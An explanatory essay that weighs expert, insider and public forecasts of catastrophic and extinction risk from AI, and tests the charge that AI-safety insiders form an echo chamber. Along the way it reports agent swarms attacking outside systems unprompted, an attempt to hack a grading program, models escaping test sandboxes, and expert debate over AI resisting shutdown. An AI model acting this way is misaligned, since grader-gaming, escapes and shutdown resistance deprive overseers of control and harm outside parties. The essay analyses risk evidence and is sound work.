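# How much agreement about AI risk is worth: judging insiders, outsiders and the charge of a bubble

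## The dispute over AI insiders and the bubble argument

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or study how to make it safe believe that it could cause a catastrophe, and some believe that it could end human life. Critics answer that these people form a closed community whose members repeat one another's beliefs, so the number who agree should carry no weight. People outside the field, who cannot inspect the most advanced systems, have to decide how much weight to give the agreement.

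The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his main claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that senior people soften their words for the press and admit their fear in private. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the posts drew 142 million views in about a day and a half. They also describe Coxon as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, though paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that some critics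 say six weeks.

The replies from people still at the company made the episode unusual. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means matching an AI system's behaviour and aims to what people want. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

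Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after the resignation. He argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, progress had sped up sharply since roughly that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

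His case for slowing down rests on those two developments and not on a probability of extinction. He also stopped short of Coxon's remedy. Coxon had written, in a post that NDTV reproduces, that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo quotes him as telling CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The heads of two competing companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to the essay, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

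### What the warnings claim

Coxon's statement combines three claims that need separate evidence. The capability claim is about what AI will be able to do and by when. The catastrophe claim is that such AI will cause severe harm on a very large scale. The extinction claim is that this harm will kill everyone. A person can accept the capability claim and reject the other two, or expect a catastrophe that most of humanity survives.

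The insiders' warnings depend heavily on AI becoming more capable. In another post that NDTV quotes, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon likewise told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), that people can use today's AI safely. Anyone who expects progress to stall can therefore reject the warning without a view on how a superintelligence would behave.

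Amodei's most concrete forecast is of a catastrophe that falls far short of killing everyone. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expects the possible damage to grow from there if AI gains power without guardrails.

Marks grouped two outcomes together when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad and checks the phrase against a standard formula from risk analysis: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hazard is the probability of the damaging event, exposure is the value of the things it could damage, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage those things. Benthall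 takes the exposure in the warnings to be, at most, every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out. He objects that the only hazard given is "AI", a term too vague to use in a calculation.

The time spans differ too. "By the end of the decade" left about four years from September 2026, while Hubinger's figure covers ten. Coxon's "could" gives no probability. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, makes the related point that a forecast of dangerous capabilities by 2030 needs separate arguments that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will eliminate humanity by that year.

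### Reading the numbers

An example helps explain the terms used in such forecasts. Suppose five engineers estimate the chance that a dam will fail within ten years, and they answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

- Each answer is a **probability**, a number between 0% (it cannot happen) and 100% (it is certain).
- **Odds** express the same judgement as a ratio of the chance for to the chance against, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9.
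- The **median** is the middle answer, here 5%. The engineer who said 60% pulls the average up to about 16% and leaves the median where it was.
- The **base rate** is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 of 100 similar dams failed within ten years, it is 3%.
- **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and results. Of all the dams to which a well-calibrated engineer gives 10%, about one in ten fails.

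Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one person's probability, not a survey median. It has no direct base rate behind it, because AI has never caused an extinction. Davila Montenegro thinks analysis is still possible, since researchers can study mechanisms, test components and collect expert judgements. Calibration is a harder problem, because nobody can tell from a single event whether 10% was the right probability for it. Anyone assessing Hubinger's calibration would have to look at his forecasts of other things.

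People who differ moderately on each of the three claims can also end up far apart on the overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees an 80% chance that AI reaches the dangerous level within ten years, a 50% chance that such AI then causes a catastrophe, and a 25% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. An outsider who halves each figure gets 1.25%, one eighth as much. The multiplication works only if each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Davila Montenegro warns that the uncertainties may be linked and that multiplying guesses can mislead. For instance, the same haste that brings dangerous capabilities sooner may also weaken the safeguards.

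In November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what AI builders and governments do, and rejected the comparison of AI development to a dice throw with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, two people may agree about the technology and still give different probabilities of disaster, because one expects companies to race and the other expects governments to stop them.

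### Who the insiders and outsiders are

An insider is someone who works on building advanced AI or on its safety. An outsider judges the risk from another field, from general forecasting or as a member of the public. Both groups include people in very different positions.

Laboratory staff are employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Coxon worked on making models more capable and Hubinger works on making them safe, so even two colleagues may be insiders in different senses. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of such companies signed a July 2026 open letter urging the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. The letter is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few people, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, since a person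 could sign it out of fear of a lesser disaster.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Hubinger and Marks belong to it and work at a laboratory, but many members work at universities and non-profit organisations. The community is also older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the concern about extinction goes back decades, to well before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

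Machine-learning researchers as a whole are a much bigger group, and most of them do not work at a leading laboratory or on AI safety. They know the methods but seldom see unreleased models. Experts in other fields, such as computer security or economics, are further from AI development but know a part of the problem that AI researchers may not. Superforecasters have forecast accurately in past tournaments but usually have no special knowledge of AI. The public has no such forecasting record and lacks the technical knowledge, though it would bear the consequences.

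Training affects how people read the same event. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked security specialists about the summer's break-ins by AI models. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits generally saw them as security incidents. He thought better security practice was the more attainable place to start, though he granted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more struck by what thousands of coordinated agents could eventually do. Outside experts do not share a single opinion that can be weighed against the insiders' opinion.

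### The bubble argument

Some critics responded to Coxon by describing his surroundings. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) wrote that Coxon was inhaling the fumes of the AI psychosis factory. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Such remarks abbreviate an argument that deserves to be stated in full and is unrelated to financial bubbles.

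1. Insiders mostly hire, fund, cite and talk to one another.
2. Their agreement therefore has few independent sources.
3. Agreement with few independent sources is weak evidence.
4. Nothing else supports the forecast.

Therefore, outsiders may disregard the forecast.

Premise 1 is a factual claim and somewhat plausible. VandeHei and Allen portray a typical Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day, then spends nights and weekends with similar enthusiasts, discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. This is a journalists' sketch, not a measurement. Premise 2 also doesn't follow from premise 1 alone, because people who talk to each other constantly may still have examined different evidence. By September 2026, for example, staff at OpenAI and at Anthropic had each seen their own company's models break into outside systems.

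Premise 3 also needs care. When many people rely on one source, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the source itself, but the source may be excellent. If a hundred residents expect a flood because they all heard the same warning, their agreement counts as only one warning, but that warning may come from an accurate river gauge. A critic therefore has to show that the insiders' sources are poor as well as few.

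Most of the dispute depends on whether premise 4 is true. If outsiders can examine the evidence themselves, they need not take the insiders' word, and it matters little how closed the community is. One Anthropic safety researcher, in a post archived by The Code, wrote that AI systems from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments into real companies, and that existing methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Outsiders can check the incidents and argue over the methods. Both points bear much more directly on whether advanced AI might do serious damage than on whether it would kill everyone, so premise 4 may be false of the catastrophe claim and closer to true of the extinction claim.

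Some of the insiders' evidence is private. VandeHei and Allen point out that the laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead. Outsiders lack this evidence, so they cannot check what insiders conclude from it. Axios took the insiders' warnings seriously because of their access, but conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

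The charge of hype is a different argument, about motive rather than closeness. Coxon answers that he left before any of his equity vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, but that covers only his own case.

### What the argument cannot establish

If all four premises are true, an outsider may treat the forecast as unsupported. Concluding that it is false would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by how people came to believe it. The nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence about the molecule, but chemists established by other means that benzene does have a ring structure. Hamiel calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous". Coxon's choice of company cannot support that verdict, which needs arguments about AI, and Hamiel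 also sets out to give those.

The origin of a belief still matters when the only reason to accept it is someone's word. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% before hearing from any insider. If insiders would have come to agree whether or not the danger was real, their agreement is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 2%. The agreement should lower the estimate only if it is more likely when the danger is unreal than when it is real, and none of the four premises implies that. Under premise 3, the agreement is weak evidence, so the argument strictly allows a small rise above 2%, and "disregard" is a simplification.

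The bubble argument also applies to sceptics. Security specialists hire, cite and talk to one another too, and their profession inclines them to see a break-in as a security problem. Hamiel sends readers to Gary Marcus, another critic of the extinction warnings, and Benthall sends them to Cal Newport. Two links are weak evidence of a closed circle, and a sketch of how Anthropic's staff spend their weekends is about as weak. But if sceptics do share most of their sources and nothing else supports their confidence, an outsider may disregard it, just as they could disregard insiders' confidence under those conditions.

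If the bubble argument applies to both insiders and sceptics, it leaves an outsider with the estimate they held before hearing from either group. Applying it to only one group requires evidence about how the groups differ in who pays them, how many of their members reached their view independently, and how well they have forecast before. A sceptic may object that the sceptical view is supported by evidence rather than by agreement among colleagues. This objection denies premise 4, and insiders can make it too.

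## What insiders, other experts and the public forecast

The bubble argument assumes that insiders agree, so it matters what they agree about and whether outsiders think the same. The public mostly learns insiders' probabilities from individual statements, such as Hubinger's. Surveys cover far more people, most of whom work neither at a leading laboratory nor on AI safety.

### What machine-learning researchers answered

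Between 5 and 24 October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The group believes this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Smaller waves took place in 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2023 results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

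For the main risk question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the latter. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the average was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

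Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions. In the first, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 47% of respondents put it at 10% or more. The second was about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI, and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. On the third, which was similar to the first, 41% did. The range of 38% to 51% is therefore the share of researchers who see at least a one-in-ten chance, not the chance itself. The median answer to each direct question was 5% or 10%.

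Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Seniority made little difference.

Researchers' views also shifted quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, so as a group they came to expect the technology sooner without becoming more afraid of it. Because the forecast date moved 13 years in little more than a year, the 2023 answers may be a poor guide to what the same people think now.

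### Two outlooks among experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Those emailed also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

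The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. People in the second cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge without anyone intending them, and they favour more caution. Much of this disagreement is about whether a very capable system would resist a shutdown. That is a technical question, which counting the experts on each side cannot settle but experiments on AI systems can help answer.

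Field also checked how well the experts knew AI safety terms. A third of them had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 63% for instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of this idea, but the detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

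Insiders may conclude that sceptics have not studied the arguments. Sceptics can reply that people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn its terminology, and that those who do learn it often do so among believers. A single survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the concern came first. Not knowing a term is also an imperfect sign of ignorance. In the same survey, 41% of the experts knew little or nothing of Markov random fields, a machine-learning tool, and safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with machine-learning concepts. Every average that Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, so the comparison between groups is fragile.

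### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It asks the same people new questions about once a month so it can later check whose forecasts were accurate. The panel began with more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the median LEAP expert is well informed but probably has no access to unreleased models.

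In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which reports the panel's first results, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) traced about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. An expert's profession explained little. Of 408 comparisons between professional groups on questions about AI progress, 32 showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

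Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defined this as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

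The experts' median year for AGI, 2050, applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who held both of their median views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%), and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. Coxon's deadline for a possible catastrophe, the end of this decade, is much earlier. However, the experts answered before most of the acceleration that Amodei described in September.

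Wave 9 followed from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for a catastrophe related to AI:

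| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no scenario was specified. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, a person who held all these median views would be giving rapid progress about a one-in-four chance. An outsider who thinks rapid progress is much more likely than that should expect a risk above 2% by 2050, even if they agree with the experts about everything else.

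The scenarios suggest that insiders and other experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, not only about how fast AI will improve, because their estimates still differ when everyone assumes rapid progress. Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that everyone will die by about 2036, while the median LEAP expert, assuming rapid progress, gives a 5% chance of a much less deadly event by 2050. One possible reason, based on the written explanations in Wave 9, is that some panellists expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

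Both groups think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups put the chance of such an event by 2031 at one in four if it happens at all, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 for the median expert. The botnet attack that Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months would easily be large enough to count.

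A second panel seems far more pessimistic, but the difference may lie mostly in what each panel counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and see the group's replies in between. They considered 24 types of risk, and for 18 of these they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody adds new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's smaller event has the same financial threshold, and LEAP's experts also put its probability above 10% over a similar period.

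### What the public thinks

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, drawn from a panel built to represent the US population. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, just over two weeks after Coxon resigned. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

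The summer's incidents and Coxon's warning may have changed few minds about the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, 63% of Americans already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many of them may not have been thinking of a superintelligence, because when asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

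Politics seems to affect these answers. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so those advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried.

The public is also worried, though it doesn't expect especially fast progress or consider disaster especially likely. In LEAP, members of the public put the chance of the smaller AI disaster by 2050 at only 35%, about half the experts' and superforecasters' figures. They also expected AI to master long software tasks later than either group did. Yet only 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

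### The results side by side

| Source and date | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence arrives | Median 5%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Random subsets of the same authors | AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Medians of 5% or 10%; 41% to 51% gave at least 10% |
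| Field, published 2025 | 111 of 1,090 people emailed | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | When most panellists will agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
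| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |
| MIT, forecasts to 2030 | 272 experts | Each of 24 risks causing, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
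| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% said too quick |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank these groups from most to least worried, partly because they cover different outcomes. A catastrophe as LEAP defines it, unlike extinction, could leave almost nine-tenths of humanity alive. Disempowerment means people permanently lose control over their future, and it need not kill anyone. A researcher who expects AI to take control without mass killing could give 30% in the AI Impacts survey and 1% in LEAP and still be consistent.

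The conditions differ as well. People answering a conditional question set aside their doubts about whether the condition will be met. Suppose someone thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of ever arriving and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing extinction. They would answer 10% to the conditional question and 5% to an unconditional one, assuming weaker AI poses no such risk.

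The forecasts cover periods from about five years to "the long run", and some results are not probabilities. A respondent who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance of happening can still be very concerned, so the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll does not mean that the public expects one.

### How wording moves the answers

Grace and colleagues tested several effects of wording in their survey by giving random groups different versions of a question. The largest effect concerned dates. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that the occupation group first had to consider particular jobs,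 such as surgeon, and that only the task group had instructions to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Forecasts also varied with the format of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. For respondents who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the equivalent was 34 years.

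The risk answers moved less, but not always in a logical direction. Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction through AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction through AI in general. Yet slightly more respondents gave at least 10% to the narrower event (51%, compared with 47%). Chance could explain a gap that small. The median still doubled, from 5% to 10%, because many people choose round numbers and the four-point difference took the share answering 10% or more past the halfway mark.

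The question with five outcomes produced the lowest share, 38%, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and respondents had to assume that the technology arrives. Both features should raise the answers. The share was probably lower because respondents had to split 100% across good and bad outcomes.

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. In 2025 the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability, because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also sure that it will not be the most popular of the three. The AGI question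 in Wave 8 avoids this problem by asking for a probability, but it is the probability that panellists will agree that AGI has arrived, and they could agree some years after it arrives or before it does.

Polls of the public vary for similar reasons. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, which may be why fewer people than in the AP-NORC poll called the pace about right. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 9 to 11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question about three weeks later, the share reached 71% only among Democrats, compared with 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents. Differences of a few points between such polls are weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

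### Where agreement is broad and where it ends

Large majorities think the risk deserves more work. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. In Field's survey, safety researchers, academics and people in industry all agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the Quinnipiac poll of the public, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

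This agreement is weaker than it looks. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work on any risk from AI, so a respondent could support it out of concern about biased hiring software. They also asked about the alignment problem as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, in which an advanced system delivers exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Just over half of respondents called it very important or one of the field's most important problems, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. 55% also believed that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

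There is no similar agreement on the size of the risk. In Field's survey, 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must hold both views. These views are compatible because a 1% chance of an event that kills 800 million people would justify a great deal of research, as would a 20% chance. Even the 1% chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Agreement on the need for research is therefore very weak evidence about which probability is closer to the truth.

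A critic therefore cannot present concern about catastrophic AI risk as limited to a closed community, although outsiders may have picked up some of it from insiders. The bubble argument is stronger against high, near-term estimates of extinction, such as Hubinger's. Most of the AI Impacts respondents who gave at least 10% were answering about a longer or unlimited period, and the median expert in LEAP gives lower odds to a less deadly event, even when assuming rapid progress.

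## Closed communities, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The first premise of the bubble argument is that insiders mostly hire, fund, cite and talk to one another. Opinion surveys can't test this because they record what people believe, not whom they listen to. Other researchers have studied it directly in the AI safety community by mapping co-authorship and interviewing members. The implications of their findings depend on the kind of closed group a critic has in mind, since some kinds mislead their members and others are a normal part of science.

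### Bubbles, echo chambers and two related ideas

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can shut out other views. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear relevant opposing views because nobody in their circle passes them on, which can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They would hear about every new development in opera but might miss their country's slide into fascism, even though no friend had told them anything false.

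Members of an echo chamber hear opposing views, but they have learned to distrust the people who hold them. By Nguyen's definition, members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and they must accept certain core beliefs to belong, some of which justify that difference in trust. A group can be partly an epistemic bubble and partly an echo chamber.

Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. A member of a bubble who meets a good counter-argument has no special reason to dismiss it, so exposure to other views is usually enough. In an echo chamber, exposure can backfire. Suppose a leader warns followers that outsiders will call their group a cult because outsiders hate the truth. When an outsider does call it a cult, the followers see the leader's prediction come true and trust the leader more. Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking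 ring in a pizza restaurant. One believer went in with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other members of his online forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

Contact between two groups is therefore evidence against a bubble but not against an echo chamber. Nguyen makes this point against studies that found American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and concluded that worries about echo chambers are overblown.

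Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. As Nguyen points out, an opponent of the Nazis during their rise to power would have been right to distrust most people. Members of an echo chamber go wrong by distrusting people simply for being outsiders, whatever those people know. An AI safety researcher who ignores a critic because the critic has never heard of instrumental convergence may or may not be making a mistake, but a researcher who ignores every critic, informed or not, is behaving like a member of an echo chamber.

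Groupthink is a different failure, which the psychologist Irving Janis described in a 1972 book to explain blunders such as the Kennedy administration's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In his account, members of a small, close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop examining alternatives and keep their doubts to themselves. This can happen even to people who read plenty of opposing views. One sign of it among insiders would be people who express alarm along with their colleagues but privately doubt that it is justified. Coxon described nearly the reverse, senior people who sound calmer in public than they are in private, but he may not know of doubts that people hide from worried colleagues.

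The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term *epistemic community* in 1992. He meant a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim, such as the scientists who pressed Mediterranean governments to control pollution. The term is descriptive, so calling AI safety an epistemic community does not imply that its members are right or wrong.

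### Why closure alone proves little

Premise 1 is true of almost every mature science. Physicists train other physicists, review their papers and decide which of them to hire, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that electrons exist.

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that such closure helps make ordinary research productive. Students learn by working through model solutions, so they come to agree on which problems matter and what counts as an answer. They can then pursue details that people who kept questioning the foundations would never reach. Ludwik Fleck had made a related point in 1935, in a history of the blood test for syphilis. He used the term *thought collective* for a group that shares a way of thinking, and argued that its members learn to see patterns that a newcomer cannot pick out. But they are also slow to notice whatever does not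 fit, and quick to explain it away.

Michael Polanyi explained in 1962 how closed specialisms can still check one another's work. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and because these neighbourhoods overlap, chains of competent judgement link all the fields. Nguyen, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, describes how outsiders rely on such chains. People trust mechanical engineers because their machines work, the engineers trust applied physicists, and the applied physicists trust theoretical physicists.

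Outsiders can test some of AI safety's claims in practice, but not others. Computer security specialists can check a reported break-in, and machine-learning researchers elsewhere can repeat many experiments on publicly available models. No technology depends on a forecast of human extinction being right, so outsiders have no practical success by which to judge the people who make such forecasts. A closed community is therefore more worrying when it makes claims of this kind.

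### Who is close enough to judge

The sociologist Harry Collins coined the term *core set* for the few people able to judge a disputed scientific result. In the 1970s he followed physicists as they argued over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Only a handful of groups had built detectors. They could not settle the matter just by checking whose detector worked, because they disagreed about whether a working detector would find any waves. They also had to judge one another's skill and care, which people further away could not do. Nearly all of them came to reject Weber's claim.

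Few people can join a core set, but it usually includes opponents. Weber and his harshest critics all belonged to this one. An outsider deciding whether to trust a small circle can therefore ask whether anyone inside it, with the same access and skill, rejects the claim.

Who belongs to the core set also depends on the claim. If the claim is that an unreleased model deceives its testers, the core set is the people who have run the tests, mostly laboratory staff or evaluators to whom the laboratory has given access. No one has tested whether advanced AI would kill everyone, and judging that claim takes more than knowledge of current models. Biologists, economists and military planners may understand other parts of the question better. Coxon's work on pretraining put him near the core set for claims about how fast models improve, but much further from it for claims about extinction.

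People just outside a core set are often more certain than those in it. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. His best-known example is nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions lay behind them and had some reservations. The most certain people were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures. The least certain distrusted the whole enterprise or favoured a rival, such as the bomber. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the producers, the line starts at a middling height, dips into a trough for the committed users and then climbs steeply.

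To place AI groups on this curve, an outsider first has to decide who produces the knowledge. For the claim that people could lose control of advanced AI, the producers are mainly the researchers who test how models behave and whether attempts to correct them succeed. The committed users accept the claim and act on it. They include campaigners, donors and laboratory staff who do other work. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, these users will be more certain of the danger than the researchers. Critics belong at the far end, where doubt is greatest.

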